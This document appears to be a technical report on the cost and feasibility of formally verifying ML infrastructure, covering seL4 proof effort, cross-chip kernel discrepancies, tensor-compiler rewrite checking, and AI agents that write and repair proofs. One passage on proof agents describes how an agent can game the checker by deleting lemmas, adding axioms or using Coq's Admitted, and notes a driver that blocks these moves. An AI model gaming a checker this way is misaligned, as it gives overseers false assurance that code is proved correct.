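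To prove only memory safety, an engineer can reduce the invariant of the absolute-value loop to i ≤ n ≤ m, and doesn't need a definition of absolute value or the assumption that the blocks don't overlap. In seL4, too, the simplest invariants were about memory layout and types, and most of the effort went into invariants about how the microkernel's algorithms work.

Proving memory safety takes a lot of work in some systems. Many of seL4's hardest invariants exist because the microkernel deletes objects and reuses their memory, which is safe only if no reference to the old object can be used again. Proving that requires facts about the whole system. An inference engine's cache manager also reuses the same memory for successive requests, so its memory safety could be hard to prove for the same reason.

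Members of the seL4 group designed Cogent, a restricted language that automates some of the proof work. Its compiler produces a proof that the C code it generates matches the source, and its type system rules out overlapping objects and bad pointers. In *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, the group reports 0.69 person-months of proof work per 100 lines for a file system in Cogent, against 1.65 per 100 lines of C for seL4. It claims a saving of only a third to a half, because it had proved just two of the file system's operations. In most speed tests, Cogent code ran within 10 to 20% of the speed of ordinary C, but copying inside a tight loop could make an operation ten times slower, which would be a serious problem in a tensor kernel.

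### Keeping a proof up to date

The work needed to repair a proof after a change depends largely on which invariants the change touches. Suppose 200 kernels in a framework have proofs that rely on the invariant that a tensor of n numbers occupies n consecutive places in memory. A developer then adds tensors that use every second place in a larger block, which avoids a copy. The change might be 50 lines long, but each of the 200 proofs used the old invariant to show that `out[i]` is the right place to write. Some kernels are now wrong and need new code, while others never receive the new kind of tensor, which somebody has to prove.

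The seL4 team has experience with real cases. The first three rows come from the 2009 paper, and the last comes from *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014).

| Change to seL4 | Size of the change | Proof work |
|---|---|---|
| Single-use reply permissions, for faster calls between programs | under 5% of the code | about 1 person-year, 17% of the original proof effort |
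| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | 12% of the prototype changed, 37% added | 1.5 to 2 person-years |
| A call that combines several existing calls | 1 day to design and write | under 1 person-week |
| Small local optimisations | about 1 day to write | 2 to 3 days |

The reply permissions took so much work to verify because the microkernel had previously created and deleted permissions only under tight controls, and now it did so in the middle of other operations. Some facts the proof needed were false at those points, so the team had to change existing invariants and prove them again for the whole microkernel.

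Verification also saves some maintenance work. Verified code doesn't need the fixes for implementation bugs that are frequent in other code. In one case an invariant showed that most of an optimisation was unnecessary, and the patch shrank from about 20 lines to one. The team also has a program that rechecks the proofs after every commit and identifies the parts that need repair.

The estimate below is for a hypothetical framework with 60 commits a day, roughly the pace of PyTorch. The mix of changes is invented, but the hours per change come from seL4, with a person-day counted as eight hours and a person-year as 1,800 hours.

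| Kind of change | Commits per day | Hours of proof repair each | Hours per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touches nothing that a proof relies on | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Local change to verified code | 28 | 20 | 560 |
| New, independent feature | 1.9 | 40 | 76 |
| Change to a widely used invariant | 0.1 | 1,800 | 180 |
| Total | 60 | | 816 |

Commits arrive seven days a week, so 816 hours of repair a day comes to 5,712 hours a week, or full-time work for about 143 people. If nine out of ten local changes needed no repair, the total would still be 312 hours a day, or full-time work for about 55 people. The rare changes to shared invariants, one commit in 600, would alone occupy more than 30 people. If repair were ten times faster, perhaps because AI systems did most of it, the team of 143 would shrink to about 14.

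These figures could be too high or too low. A local change to a simple kernel may take far less than 20 hours, but a change to a shared invariant would probably break more lemmas in a program much larger than seL4 than it did in seL4.

Hiring enough people wouldn't remove the delay. While one person spends two to three days repairing a proof, another 120 to 180 commits land, and some of them may change the code that the proof covers. By comparison, vLLM's ordinary tests take one to two hours.

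The seL4 team limits proof upkeep by slowing changes to the verified code. Developers usually try out changes in an experimental branch, and merge them into the main version only after talking to the people who maintain the proofs. The verified version is slower as a result. In the 2014 paper by Klein and colleagues, it took 227 processor cycles to pass a message between programs, compared with 188 for the fastest unverified version. The team saw no fundamental obstacle to verifying the faster code. But the gains were small and the best optimisations changed with each generation of processors, so proving them again wasn't always worth the effort.

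## Choosing parts that can be specified and proved

The effort needed for a proof grows roughly with the square of the code's length, so small parts are the obvious place to start. But even a small part needs a specification and a formal semantics, and much of the machine-learning stack lacks one or the other. In most of the successful proofs, people worked around this by using a simpler version of the computation as its specification.

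### How far five platforms agree

Wen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how much results differ between chips. They started from about 4,000 real PyTorch models and recorded the graph of operations that each one runs. They cut random pieces out of these graphs, joined the pieces into 100,000 new models of about 1,000 operations each, and ran every model with the same random inputs on five platforms. Two outputs a and b counted as equal if all their numbers satisfied

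|a − b| ≤ 0.0005 + 0.0001 × |b|,

a formula from the test suites of TensorFlow and PyTorch. The last column of the table covers the 87,840 models that ran on all five platforms.

| Platform | Operators with hardware acceleration | Models whose output differed from Nvidia's |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 488 | (reference) |
| AMD MI300X | 488 | 0.2% |
| Intel Max 1100 | 449 | 0.4% |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 407 | 5.1% |
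| Apple M4 Pro | 332 | 14.1% |

These models are artificial and their inputs random, so they probably encounter unusual operators and extreme values more often than real models do. Longer models are also more likely to fail because they have more operations. If each operation on the Mac independently had a 1 in 6,600 chance of going wrong, 14% of models with 1,000 operations would have at least one error.

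Some of the differences are bugs. On the Mac, the operator that pads a tensor with extra elements overwrites the existing ones with corrupted data when the padding is very long (beyond 65,536 elements for a one-dimensional tensor). Padding is easy to specify, and an attempt to prove this kernel correct would probably have exposed the fault. The team found 11 faulty operators on the Mac and 13 on Huawei's chip.

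In other cases where platforms differ, there is no right answer. Dividing a positive integer by zero gives 4,294,967,295 on Nvidia's chip, 0 on the Mac, and the original number plus one on AMD's. A specification can exclude zero divisors with a precondition, or it can permit any result. If it permits any result, all three platforms comply, but the proof no longer shows that a model gives the same answer on each.

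A tolerance has a similar weakness. The formula above lets two numbers near 10 differ by 0.0015. Suppose a language model's two best candidates for the next token score 10.000 and 10.001. Two platforms can both stay within the tolerance and still choose different tokens, and their texts may have little in common after that.

Graphics programming has an even looser standard. Shaders are programs that compute what a screen displays, and *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (Donaldson, 2026) explains that their languages deliberately leave floating-point precision open so that many kinds of GPU can comply. A shader therefore has no single correct image, and Donaldson, who has worked on both verification and fuzzing, considers it impossible to verify a compiler against such rules.

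Memory safety, by contrast, has the same specification on every chip. AMD's platform reported about 1,700 fewer out-of-bounds errors than Nvidia's on the same 100,000 models. Many models that stopped with a clear error on Nvidia's chip ran on AMD's and produced plausible output. Wen and colleagues attribute this to missing bounds checks and warn of possible security holes.

### Threads, closed libraries and Python

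Thousands of threads run a GPU kernel at once. A data race occurs when two of them access the same memory location, at least one writes to it, and nothing determines which goes first. In 2011, Donaldson and colleagues began work on GPUVerify, a tool that tries to prove automatically that a kernel has no data races.

If thread number t of a kernel computes `out[t] = fabsf(in[t])`, no two threads write to the same place, because their numbers differ. GPUVerify generalises this argument. A race always involves exactly two threads, so the tool checks one arbitrary pair and assumes almost nothing about what the others write. It also checks only one order of execution. That is enough if the threads coordinate only through barriers (points where they wait for one another), because a kernel without races then gives the same result in every order. The tool guesses loop invariants from a list of common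 patterns and discards those it can't prove.

GPUVerify handled most kernels in the public benchmark suites of the time, and a Finnish company found a defect by running it on the company's own suite. It has trouble when the place a thread writes to depends on what other threads wrote earlier. For example, in a kernel that copies only the non-zero numbers of a tensor, the threads first work out together where each number goes, and then write. The positions are all different, but GPUVerify discards the information that would show this, so it reports a race that can't happen. Users could supply the missing facts by hand.

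Some kernels can write to the same position more than once. PyTorch's `max_unpool2d` writes numbers to positions listed in another tensor. When that list contained repeats, Wen and colleagues got three different outputs from 10,000 identical runs on AMD's chip, but only one on Nvidia's. A proof that this kernel always gives the same result would need a specification that rules out repeated positions.

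GPUVerify relies on an SMT solver, a program that searches for values that make a set of logical and arithmetic formulas true, or shows that there are none. Swapping one solver for another could change the running time dramatically, and simplifying the program being verified sometimes made its proof much slower for no apparent reason. According to Donaldson, production teams at Amazon Web Services have had related trouble with Dafny, a language with a built-in automatic verifier: verified code has stopped passing verification after small, seemingly unrelated edits. This is a serious drawback for a codebase with 50 commits a day.

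Even a race-free kernel depends on the compiler that turns it into machine code, and for GPU programs that compiler is often part of the manufacturer's driver. Donaldson's group tested compilers for OpenCL, a GPU programming language, and found more than 50 bugs, most of them in commercial products.

Closed libraries such as cuBLAS are a harder case. To prove something about code that calls cuBLAS, an engineer has to assume a specification for it, for example that it returns the matrix product to within some tolerance and writes only to the output matrix C. If cuBLAS breaks that assumption on some input, the proof doesn't apply to that input. The trusted part, meaning the code that must be correct for the guarantee to hold, therefore includes the whole library.

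Python causes trouble higher up. Verification tools rarely work on a Python model directly. Usually a program exports the model to a graph of operations first, and one common way is to run the model once and record what happens:

```python
def f(x):
    if x.sum() > 0:
        return 2 * x
    return x
```

If the recording uses a tensor whose sum is greater than zero, the graph contains only the doubling. A proof about that graph can be valid and still not hold for the Python function, which returns other inputs unchanged. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) lists several other ways the exported model can differ from the running one, such as different operator versions or padding conventions.

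### One rewrite rule, worked by hand

A tensor compiler speeds up a model partly by replacing pieces of its graph with faster equivalents. The original piece serves as the specification for its replacement, so nobody has to write a separate one. XLA, a compiler that Google's engineers work on, has hundreds of these replacement rules in its algebraic simplifier, which runs every time XLA compiles a program.

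Arora, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *TensorRight*, discuss a rule whose two sides both shrink a tensor Y and then set part of it to zero:

- Left side: keep the first half of every axis (rounding up), then set to zero each element whose indices are all 1 or more.
- Right side: keep every second element along every axis, then zero the same positions.

Counting starts at 0. For a tensor with one axis, say Y = [5, 6, 7, 8], the left side gives [5, 6] and then [5, 0]. The right side gives [5, 7] and then [5, 0], so the rule works. Now take a 4 × 4 matrix:

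```
 1  2  3  4
 5  6  7  8
 9 10 11 12
13 14 15 16
```

The left side keeps the top left corner, rows [1, 2] and [5, 6], which zeroing turns into [1, 2] and [5, 0]. The right side keeps rows [1, 3] and [9, 11], which become [1, 3] and [9, 0], so the two sides give different results.

The side condition follows from looking at one position (i₁, …, iᵣ) in the output. It escapes zeroing only if at least one of its indices is 0. The left side puts Y[i₁, …, iᵣ] there and the right side puts Y[2i₁, …, 2iᵣ], which is the same element only if every index is 0. With a single axis, position 0 is the only one that escapes, so the rule always holds. With two or more axes, a position such as (0, 1) escapes too, provided that the second axis still has at least two elements after the halving, which means that it had at least three before. So, leaving aside empty tensors, the rule is valid for every Y exactly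 when

Y has one axis, or no axis of Y is longer than 2.

A developer who tested the rule only on vectors would never see it fail.

TensorRight proves rules of this sort for any number of axes and any sizes. Its users write each rule in a small language in which one symbol can stand for any number of axes that behave alike. For each rule, the tool calculates a number k such that if the rule holds for up to k axes, it also holds for more. For each number of axes up to k, it then uses an SMT solver to search for a tensor and a position where the two sides of the rule differ. The solver treats the tensor as an unknown function from positions to values, and the sizes as integers without an upper limit, so if it finds no difference, the rule holds for every size for that number of axes.

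TensorRight could express 121 of the 175 rules in XLA's simplifier and prove 115, nearly all in under a second each. The best earlier automatic tool could express 18 of the rules and prove 16, and only for fixed shapes. TensorRight's language cannot express operators that depend on how the numbers are laid out in memory, such as reshape, which regroups a tensor's elements into a new shape.

The tool can also help developers write more general rules. One XLA rule merges a tensor's padding into the convolution that follows it, but only if the padding adds nothing between the elements and the convolution doesn't spread them out. XLA's developers chose not to work out the general case, according to a comment in the code.

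The arithmetic is manageable for one axis. Suppose the padding step puts p zeros in front of the tensor and q zeros between neighbouring elements. Element j, counting from 0, then sits at position p + j(q + 1). If the convolution spaces its input out by a factor d, it multiplies every position by d, and it then adds l zeros of its own in front. Element j ends up at

l + dp + j × d(q + 1).

A single convolution gives the same layout if it adds l + dp zeros in front and spaces the elements by d(q + 1). With p = 1, q = 1, d = 2 and l = 0, the tensor [5, 7] becomes [0, 5, 0, 7] and then [0, 0, 5, 0, 0, 0, 7]. The single convolution starts with two zeros and spaces the elements by 4, which gives the same list. Adding the two amounts of front padding, as the restricted rule does, would put the 5 one place too early. Arora and colleagues used TensorRight to prove the general rule.

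These proofs assume that the solver, TensorRight and its definitions of XLA's operators are correct. They also cover each rule only as written in TensorRight's language. The separate C++ code in XLA that finds the pattern and builds the replacement could omit a side condition that the proved rule includes. But each rule is proved independently, so proving twice as many takes about twice the work, and adding a rule doesn't affect the old proofs.

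### Splitting a model across chips

Large models don't fit on one chip, so frameworks split the work. For the matrix product in the first section, one chip can add up half of the terms for each entry and a second chip the other half:

Cᵢⱼ = (Aᵢ₁B₁ⱼ + … + AᵢₕBₕⱼ) + (Aᵢ,ₕ₊₁Bₕ₊₁,ⱼ + … + AᵢₖBₖⱼ)

The chips then exchange and add their partial sums. The single-chip graph is the specification, and a proof must show that the split-up graph computes the same function.

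A bug in one of Amazon's libraries shows how a split-up or optimised graph can produce wrong results without an error message. The code held the results for several texts in one list, ordered by token first and by text second. With two texts A and B of three tokens each, the order was A1, B1, A2, B2, A3, B3. The code regrouped the list into two rows of three, which gave [A1, B1, A2] and [B2, A3, B3]. The output had the right shape, but each row mixed the two texts. The correct version regroups the list into three rows of two and then swaps rows and columns.

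Zulkifli, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Computational Graphs in Production-Grade Distributed Machine Learning Frameworks*, built Scalify, a tool that catches this kind of error. It loads both graphs into a data structure that groups expressions known to be equal. It then merges groups whenever a rewrite rule shows that they are equal, for instance the rule that a sum of partial products equals the whole product. If the outputs of the two graphs end up in the same group, the graphs are equivalent. Otherwise, Scalify identifies the operations where the graphs diverge and the corresponding lines of code.

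Applied naively, this method takes far too much time and memory on a large model. Scalify therefore cuts the graphs into layers and checks each pair of layers separately. Language models repeat nearly identical layers many times, so Scalify stores the result for one layer and reuses it for others with the same structure. It checked a version of Llama 3.1 with 405 billion weights within minutes on an ordinary machine. It also found five previously unknown bugs in two of Amazon's frameworks, and it detected and located 17 of 19 known bugs that the team reproduced.

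Because Scalify cuts the graphs into pieces, it may miss an equivalence that spans two of them and reject a correct graph. It shouldn't accept an incorrect one as long as its rewrite rules are right. The check also assumes that the single-chip graph is correct, along with all the software below the graph, including the kernels. A model that passes can therefore still perform badly because of a software bug, although Zulkifli and colleagues argue that developers can rule this out. The study of five platforms found two dozen operators that don't compute what their place in the graph stands for.

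TrainVerify is an older tool with the same goal for training, where the framework's plan for dividing up the work is easy to get wrong. The Scalify paper, which presents it as a competitor, describes how it works. TrainVerify turns both graphs into logical formulas and gives them to an SMT solver. Formulas that multiply unknown numbers together are hard for solvers, so the tool first shrinks the tensors, assuming that the operations are linear. Verifying a very large model can still take days. TrainVerify also needs a record of which piece of which tensor went to which chip, and many production frameworks don't keep one. Its trusted part therefore includes the solver, that record, and the argument for shrinking the tensors.

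Both tools check the graph that a framework produces, not the framework's own code. A developer can rerun Scalify on the new graph after any change to the splitting code, without repairing a proof. Someone still has to write rules for new kinds of operation. But a check takes minutes, well within the time a project like vLLM already takes to test a commit, so graph checking suits fast-changing code better than any proof about the framework itself.

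### The step from compiler to chip

Specialised chips offer large operations, such as a whole linear layer (a matrix multiplication followed by adding a constant to each output), as if they were single instructions. To use one, a compiler has to replace the software version of the operation with commands that set up and start the chip. *Verification of Compiler-to-Accelerator Mappings for Machine Learning Accelerators* (Gaonkar, He and colleagues, 2026) presents Bolt, a framework for proving that the software version and the chip produce the same output tensors from the same inputs.

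This proof needs a formal semantics of the hardware, so the team used two open-source chips that already had formal models. These models define how each command changes the chip's state, including the loops that run inside the hardware.

A hypothetical chip with four parallel units shows how the method works. Pass n of the hardware loop computes outputs 4n to 4n + 3, and unit u stores its result in its own memory at position n. The software version computes one output at a time. The user first rewrites the software loop so that it also handles four outputs per pass. Then the user states how the two memories correspond. After n passes,

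software[j] = unit[j mod 4][⌊j/4⌋] for every j < 4n.

Bolt joins the two programs into one that runs them side by side, with this statement as its loop invariant. An SMT solver checks that each loop iteration preserves the invariant. If every iteration does, the outputs match at the end.

Programs for real chips are much more complex. For a linear layer on a chip called FlexASR, the joined program has 29 loops, nested up to seven deep. Bolt proved this mapping and several others, and Gaonkar and colleagues know of no earlier tool that had handled anything as complex.

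The user does much of the work by hand, with step-by-step guidance. Bolt also replaces unknown sizes with specific numbers before calling the solver, again to avoid multiplying unknowns, so its proofs cover only particular sizes, while TensorRight's cover all of them. The hardware model is among the things that must be trusted, since the proof cannot detect a chip that behaves differently from the model. The same method could in principle apply to Nvidia's GPUs, but only for operations whose internal behaviour had been modelled in the same detail.

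### Networks defined inside a proof assistant

TorchLean, by George and colleagues, avoids the gap between Python and the exported graph by having users define and train networks in Lean instead, which is both a programming language and a proof checker. A tensor's shape is part of its type, so a network whose layers have incompatible shapes won't compile. The network becomes a graph with a precise mathematical meaning, and the same graph is used to run the network, train it and prove properties of it.

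The main theorem about training is that if every operation's rule for computing derivatives is correct, the whole procedure gives the correct gradient for any graph of supported operations, however large. For example, suppose a network has one weight w, input x and target t, with output y = wx and error E = (y − t)². To find how E changes with w, a framework works backwards. It first computes the derivative of E with respect to y, which is 2(y − t), and then multiplies by x, the derivative of y with respect to w. Each operation has its own rule for this backward step.

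Most of Huawei's 13 faulty operators carry out such backward steps. The theorem would not have caught the faults, because it covers the mathematical definitions of the operations and not the kernels. For speed, TorchLean can call kernels written in CUDA, including ones for matrix multiplication and attention (the operation by which a language model relates tokens to one another). The team labels these calls as unproved. TorchLean also has a proof that FlashAttention, a faster method for computing attention, gives the same result as the standard formula, but the proof covers only the method and not any GPU code.

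Rounding remains a problem here too. Lean can interpret the same network with exact numbers, with 32-bit floating-point numbers or with intervals guaranteed to contain the true value. A theorem proved for exact numbers does not automatically hold for the 32-bit version, and the CUDA kernels may round differently from that version. TorchLean guarantees nothing about PyTorch or vLLM, so people who run a model in either have, at best, a proved reference to compare that software with.

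### Properties that don't depend on the arithmetic

Some valuable properties involve no tensor arithmetic. *AI Security Priorities (2026)*, a research agenda, suggests verifying that sensitive processes stay isolated, that access controls determine what each process can read or write, and that limits on sending data out of a system are enforced. Rules like these are much shorter to write down than a definition of correct matrix multiplication on five kinds of chip. According to the agenda, formal verification is likely to secure a substantial share of the vulnerable components, but not all of them.

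In a study published on 4 June 2026, RAND set out to determine whether formal methods could meaningfully secure the infrastructure that AI runs on, according to *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026), a Society Speaks discussion page about the study. RAND's design for secure data centres, published in August, divides the system into separate zones, connects some of them by data diodes (links that carry data in only one direction), and calls for formal verification of the protocols between zones. It also keeps features to a minimum, which makes the proofs shorter.

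An inference engine is a more ambitious target. Donaldson thinks its specification is unusually clean for such a large system, because a transformer, the usual kind of language model, computes its next token as a well-defined function of the weights and the preceding tokens. Imperial College London and the Swiss university EPFL have started a project called Keystone to build an engine and prove that it computes this function, even with optimisations that store and reuse earlier results. Donaldson also wants guarantees that users who share a GPU stay isolated from one another.

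The function has a clean definition only in exact arithmetic, so a proof of this kind has to deal with rounding. One option is to leave the arithmetic unspecified and let f stand for whatever the kernels compute. Suppose two prompts begin with the same 500 tokens, and the engine stores the result of f on those tokens to reuse for the second prompt. To show that this reuse is safe, an engineer has to prove that the engine returns a stored result only when all 500 tokens match. The proof works for any f that always gives the same result for the same tokens. Kernels that behave like AMD's unpooling operator would break that assumption, and kernels that round differently depending on which other requests are in the batch might too.

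## What AI-written proofs change

The figure of 20 person-years for a proof of 10,000 lines comes from a proof that people wrote by hand. AI agents (language models that run in a loop with tools such as a file editor) now write many proofs with little human help. The argument that verification takes too much work still holds unless writing proofs is most of that work and agents can also repair them when the code changes.

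### How an agent gets a proof accepted

*Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan, Kan and Ertel, 2026) describes a typical loop in a system called Aria. A driver program names a lemma. The agent, which runs on Claude Opus 4.7, reads the file, looks up definitions and earlier lemmas, and writes a complete proof. The proof checker Coq then checks it step by step. When a step fails, the driver sends back the line number, the error message and the goal still open at that point, and the agent revises its proof, up to 30 times.

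*ProofCoder* (Afonso, Lynce and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a C program. The loop invariant is that every array element before position i lies within the range of a signed 32-bit integer. The lemma requires the same for any position k ≤ i.

1. The agent applies the invariant to k directly. Coq rejects the proof and returns k < i as an open goal, because the invariant doesn't cover position i itself.
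2. The agent splits the proof into two cases, k < i and k = i. The invariant settles the case k < i.
3. For k = i, one of the lemma's assumptions already states that element i is in range, but it does so through a named definition, so Coq doesn't match it to the goal. The agent looks up the definition and expands it, and an automatic procedure for integer arithmetic finishes the proof.

An older system, AutoRocq, found the same two cases but never expanded the definition, and it used up its budget rewriting other parts of the goal. On 280 hard lemmas from C programs and the Linux kernel, ProofCoder proved 60% and AutoRocq 47%. Nobody knows how many of the rest are provable.

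Agents can also try to get around the checker. An agent could delete a hard lemma, add an axiom that assumes the result, or use Coq's `Admitted` command, which accepts a lemma without a proof. Aria's driver blocks all three.

### Why a wrong specification gets through

The proof checker rejects any faulty step, so nobody needs to trust the model that wrote the proof. The specification still needs checking, because the checker will accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

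As with the sorting function, a specification can be too weak. Fixing a bug in the plotting library Matplotlib that cut off part of some histograms requires computing the smallest box that contains every point of the plot. A specification that required only that the box contain every point would allow a box a thousand times too large, so *SWE-PROOF* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) also requires at least one point on each of the four sides.

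Ma and colleagues built such specifications for 500 real bug reports and feature requests, and tested Claude Opus 4.8 on them. About a quarter of the patches that passed every hidden test still gave wrong results on some input. When the agent received a correct formal specification, it resolved 95.1% of the issues, up from 85.0% without one. When it had to write the specification itself, it did no better than without one, and only 56% of its specifications passed an audit. Most of those that failed covered only part of the required behaviour. The process that produced the correct specifications had access to the known fix and its tests, which don't exist yet when somebody adds a feature to PyTorch.

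Trying to prove a specification can expose some of its faults. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) let agents submit a proof that no program could satisfy a specification, and this turned up several errors that human reviewers had missed. This doesn't catch a specification that is too weak, because plenty of programs satisfy it.

Some fields, such as cryptography, already have good specifications. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) describes translating production cryptographic code from Rust into Lean, where AI provers prove it correct against existing libraries of cryptographic definitions. For a tensor kernel, the nearest equivalent to such a specification is a slower PyTorch operator that computes the same thing.

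### Proofs for theorems that people have stated

Kan and colleagues ran Aria on Iris, a Coq library for proving properties of concurrent programs that share memory. They removed the proofs of all 4,257 lemmas in its four core modules but kept the statements and everything else. Aria proved every lemma, 79% of them at the first attempt. The run took about 380 hours of model time, or 16 days, and people did nothing except start it. The hardest lemma took 4.7 hours.

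The original proofs are public, so the model's training data may have included them. The agent had no network access, and Kan and colleagues report that its proofs differ from the published ones except in trivial cases. They also gave Aria 72 lemmas that had no Lean proofs, taken from an unfinished translation of Iris into Lean. Aria proved them all in under two hours, though Coq versions of the same modules were available to learn from.

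Aria proved lemmas that Iris's developers had already chosen. They have refined the library for more than a decade, and their division of the work into lemmas solves much of the problem in advance. Lemma size also matters. The Lean translation splits the same mathematics into 72 lemmas instead of the 49 in Coq, and Aria proved 90% of the Lean lemmas at the first attempt, compared with 76% of the Coq ones.

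Proofs about translated programs are harder. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) describes a prover that solved nearly everything in several established test sets, including 597 of 600 proof tasks from industrial software. In another test, agents wrote Rust solutions to programming problems, translated them into Lean, and stated properties of the translated programs. Proofs of these properties have to deal with numbers that overflow and array positions out of range, much as a proof about a tensor kernel would. The prover proved 1,054 of 2,000 statements (53%), with a limit of 30 minutes each. Some of the statements were deliberately false, so this figure understates the prover's ability.

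### Whole programs written for proof

Vero tests whether agents can keep a whole codebase consistent. It has 43 Lean projects based on real software, with 743 functions and 2,705 specifications in total. In the main test, the agent receives the specifications and has 90 minutes to write both the functions and the proofs. The best configuration, GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting, completed 27 of the projects, and Claude Opus 4.8 completed eight.

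GPT-5.5 proved 87% of the individual specifications, so its failures were concentrated. In a typical unfinished project, a cluster of specifications depended on a few shared invariants that the agent never found. Finding invariants was also most of the work in the seL4 proof. In the other agents' runs, specifications that needed no supporting lemmas passed 84% of the time, compared with 51% for those at the end of a chain of four or more lemmas. Time was also a limit, since Claude was still writing proofs when many of its runs ended.

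The proofs were sometimes easier when the agent could choose the code. In five runs, an agent replaced an algorithm that was hard to verify with a simpler one that met the same specifications. It proved all 250 specifications in those runs, compared with 201 when it had to use the original code. But the simpler code was less efficient, and a project like vLLM can't easily give up efficiency in its kernels.

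The largest AI-written proof effort of this kind is also the least controlled. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) reports on 37 days in which one person directed five long-running agents. The agents made 2,087 commits to a repository of mathematics, and in the last week also built a small verified compiler and a chip design. They averaged 56 commits a day, which happens to match PyTorch's recent rate. But they were mostly adding theorems to their own repository, while someone verifying PyTorch would have to keep up with changes that hundreds of other people make for other reasons.

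Hickey worked on designs and specifications and never reviewed a proof. For each specification, the agents also wrote a simpler restatement and proved that the specification implies it. A reader of the restatement may therefore miss part of what was proved, but won't be misled into believing something stronger.

The work still required a lot of human attention. In the only period measured, just under five days at the end, Hickey spent at least 37 hours on the project, or more than seven hours a day. Hickey is a specialist in formal methods and does not claim that the results would carry over to other people. The cost per theorem can't be calculated from the project's records, and Hickey withdrew an early estimate of verification overhead after a second run changed it by a factor of 52. The chip's guarantee is also partial. In the version first submitted for manufacture, only 288 of the 902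 one-bit storage cells came from designs that Lean had checked.

Hickey's figures allow a rough test of the argument about proof effort. The agents wrote over 320,000 lines of Lean in 37 days, or about 8,600 a day, so a proof as long as seL4's 165,000 lines would take them 19 days. If proof length grows with the square of code length, a 100,000-line program needs about 23 million lines of proof, which would take the same agents seven years, and a million-line program needs 2.3 billion lines, which would take them more than 700 years. These estimates are meaningful only to an order of magnitude, because Lean mathematics differs from Isabelle proofs about C, and many groups of agents could work at once. Still, on these numbers AI makes verifying tens of thousands of lines of code look practical, but a tightly connected million-line framework would remain hard to verify.

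### Repairing proofs after a change

*Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent* (Rinard, 2026) has the best figures on small repairs. It covers Axon, a compiler that a coding agent wrote in Lean under human supervision. Axon's optimisations are not themselves proved correct, but each one produces a certificate, a record of why the optimised program does the same as the original, and a verified checker rejects the optimisation if the certificate is invalid.

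Rinard generated random programs to find faults, including valid optimisations that the checker rejected, and then had an agent (Claude Opus 4.8) repair them. In the first round, seven repairs changed the verified checker, so the agent also had to repair its correctness proof. Together the seven repairs added 111 lines of code and 523 lines of proof. Each took 35 to 79 minutes, with an average of 52. The average cost at list prices was about $16, excluding failed attempts.

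The hypothetical framework with 60 commits a day would have 28 local changes to verified code each day, which would take people 560 hours of proof repair. At 52 minutes per repair, agents would run for about 24 hours a day and cost roughly $440. One repair would also take less time than vLLM's ordinary tests. This is the strongest evidence against the argument that proofs are too expensive to maintain, but it comes from a compiler designed around its proofs, and nobody else was changing the code at the same time.

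The same experiment shows that a program can be wrong even when its proof is valid. Axon's proofs rely on a model of the processor's instructions, and an unproved component prints those instructions as text. Rinard ran 8,200 random instruction sequences on both the model and a real machine, and 82% of them exposed a fault in the model or the printer. One fault was that the model compared floating-point numbers as if their bits were integers, which reverses the order of negative numbers, so −1 counts as less than −2.

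Changes to a shared invariant take much longer. *AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs* (Wang, 2026) describes such a change in a verified garbage collector, a C program that finds and frees memory no longer in use. The collector divides objects by age and usually examines only the young ones. The original proof assumed that an old object never points to a young one, which was true as long as programs couldn't modify existing objects.

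Suppose a program changes an old object x to point to a young object y, and nothing else points to y. A collector that looks only at young objects would free y while x still points to it. The new version of the code therefore keeps a list of such pointers, and the old invariant no longer holds. OpenAI's Codex agent proposed a new invariant, that every pointer from an old object to a young one is on the list, and Wang accepted it after checking that it fitted the algorithm.

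The repair took 12 days in April and May 2026, with 59 hours of agent activity and 415 prompts from a human. People had already spent more than a year on the groundwork. At its recent pace, PyTorch would merge about 670 commits in 12 days.

Coq accepted the main theorem on 29 April. Two days later, an audit found that the specification of the C code still contained the old assumption. The proof was valid, but it excluded the programs that the change was meant to support. An automatic repair system that stopped once Coq accepted the proof would have left that mistake in place.

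Concurrent code, which an inference engine needs to serve many requests at once, is harder still. In *VerusWeave*, Ribeiro, Afonso and colleagues (2026) removed pieces of proof from concurrent Rust programs and gave agents 20 minutes to restore them. Four agent systems using GPT-5.6 Luna filled 75% to 85% of 75 single gaps. When all the selected proofs in a module were missing, the systems restored only 5 to 8 of 17 modules. These tests measure how well agents rebuild a proof of working code that hasn't changed. Adapting a proof to new code may also require a new invariant, as it did for the garbage collector.

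### Code that already exists

Most of these successes involve code that people or agents wrote with a proof in mind. Galois and its partner Math, Inc. chose a harder case for their High Voltage project, about 1,200 lines of the Linux kernel that were not written for verification. This code carries out the WireGuard handshake, in which two computers agree on the keys for a private network connection. Galois is using Coq with mature tools for C programs, and Math, Inc. is attempting the same proof in Lean, where the tools are newer. The project's page still describes the proof as planned and reports no result. The partners have promised either a finished proof or a detailed account of what stopped them.

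Under the square law, verifying 1,200 lines at seL4's pace would take only about three and a half person-months, though the law tends to underestimate the effort for small programs. A success would therefore be better evidence of speed, and of the ability to verify code as it stands, than of the ability to verify large programs.

The most relevant result for machine learning comes from *LARK* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, November 2026), which took ten GPU kernels at random from popular open-source engines for serving language models. Its system proved that nine compute the same function as a PyTorch reference and found a previously unknown data race in the tenth.

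People first define in Lean how a GPU behaves and what each instruction does, once for each GPU language. For each kernel, a program then combines these definitions into a mathematical description of the whole kernel. LARK checks that no two threads interfere with each other. An agent divides the description into segments, and Lean checks that they together make up the original description. Finally, agents prove that each segment matches the corresponding part of the PyTorch reference.

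A matrix-multiplication kernel of about 300 lines shows why the check for races matters. It copies one slab of each matrix at a time into memory that 32 threads share, then multiplies the slabs. If the programmer forgets the barrier at the end of each pass, one thread can overwrite a slab while another is still reading it. The kernel can still pass every test, because on a particular GPU the read may always finish first. LARK's check rejects the kernel and identifies two threads that use the same memory cell.

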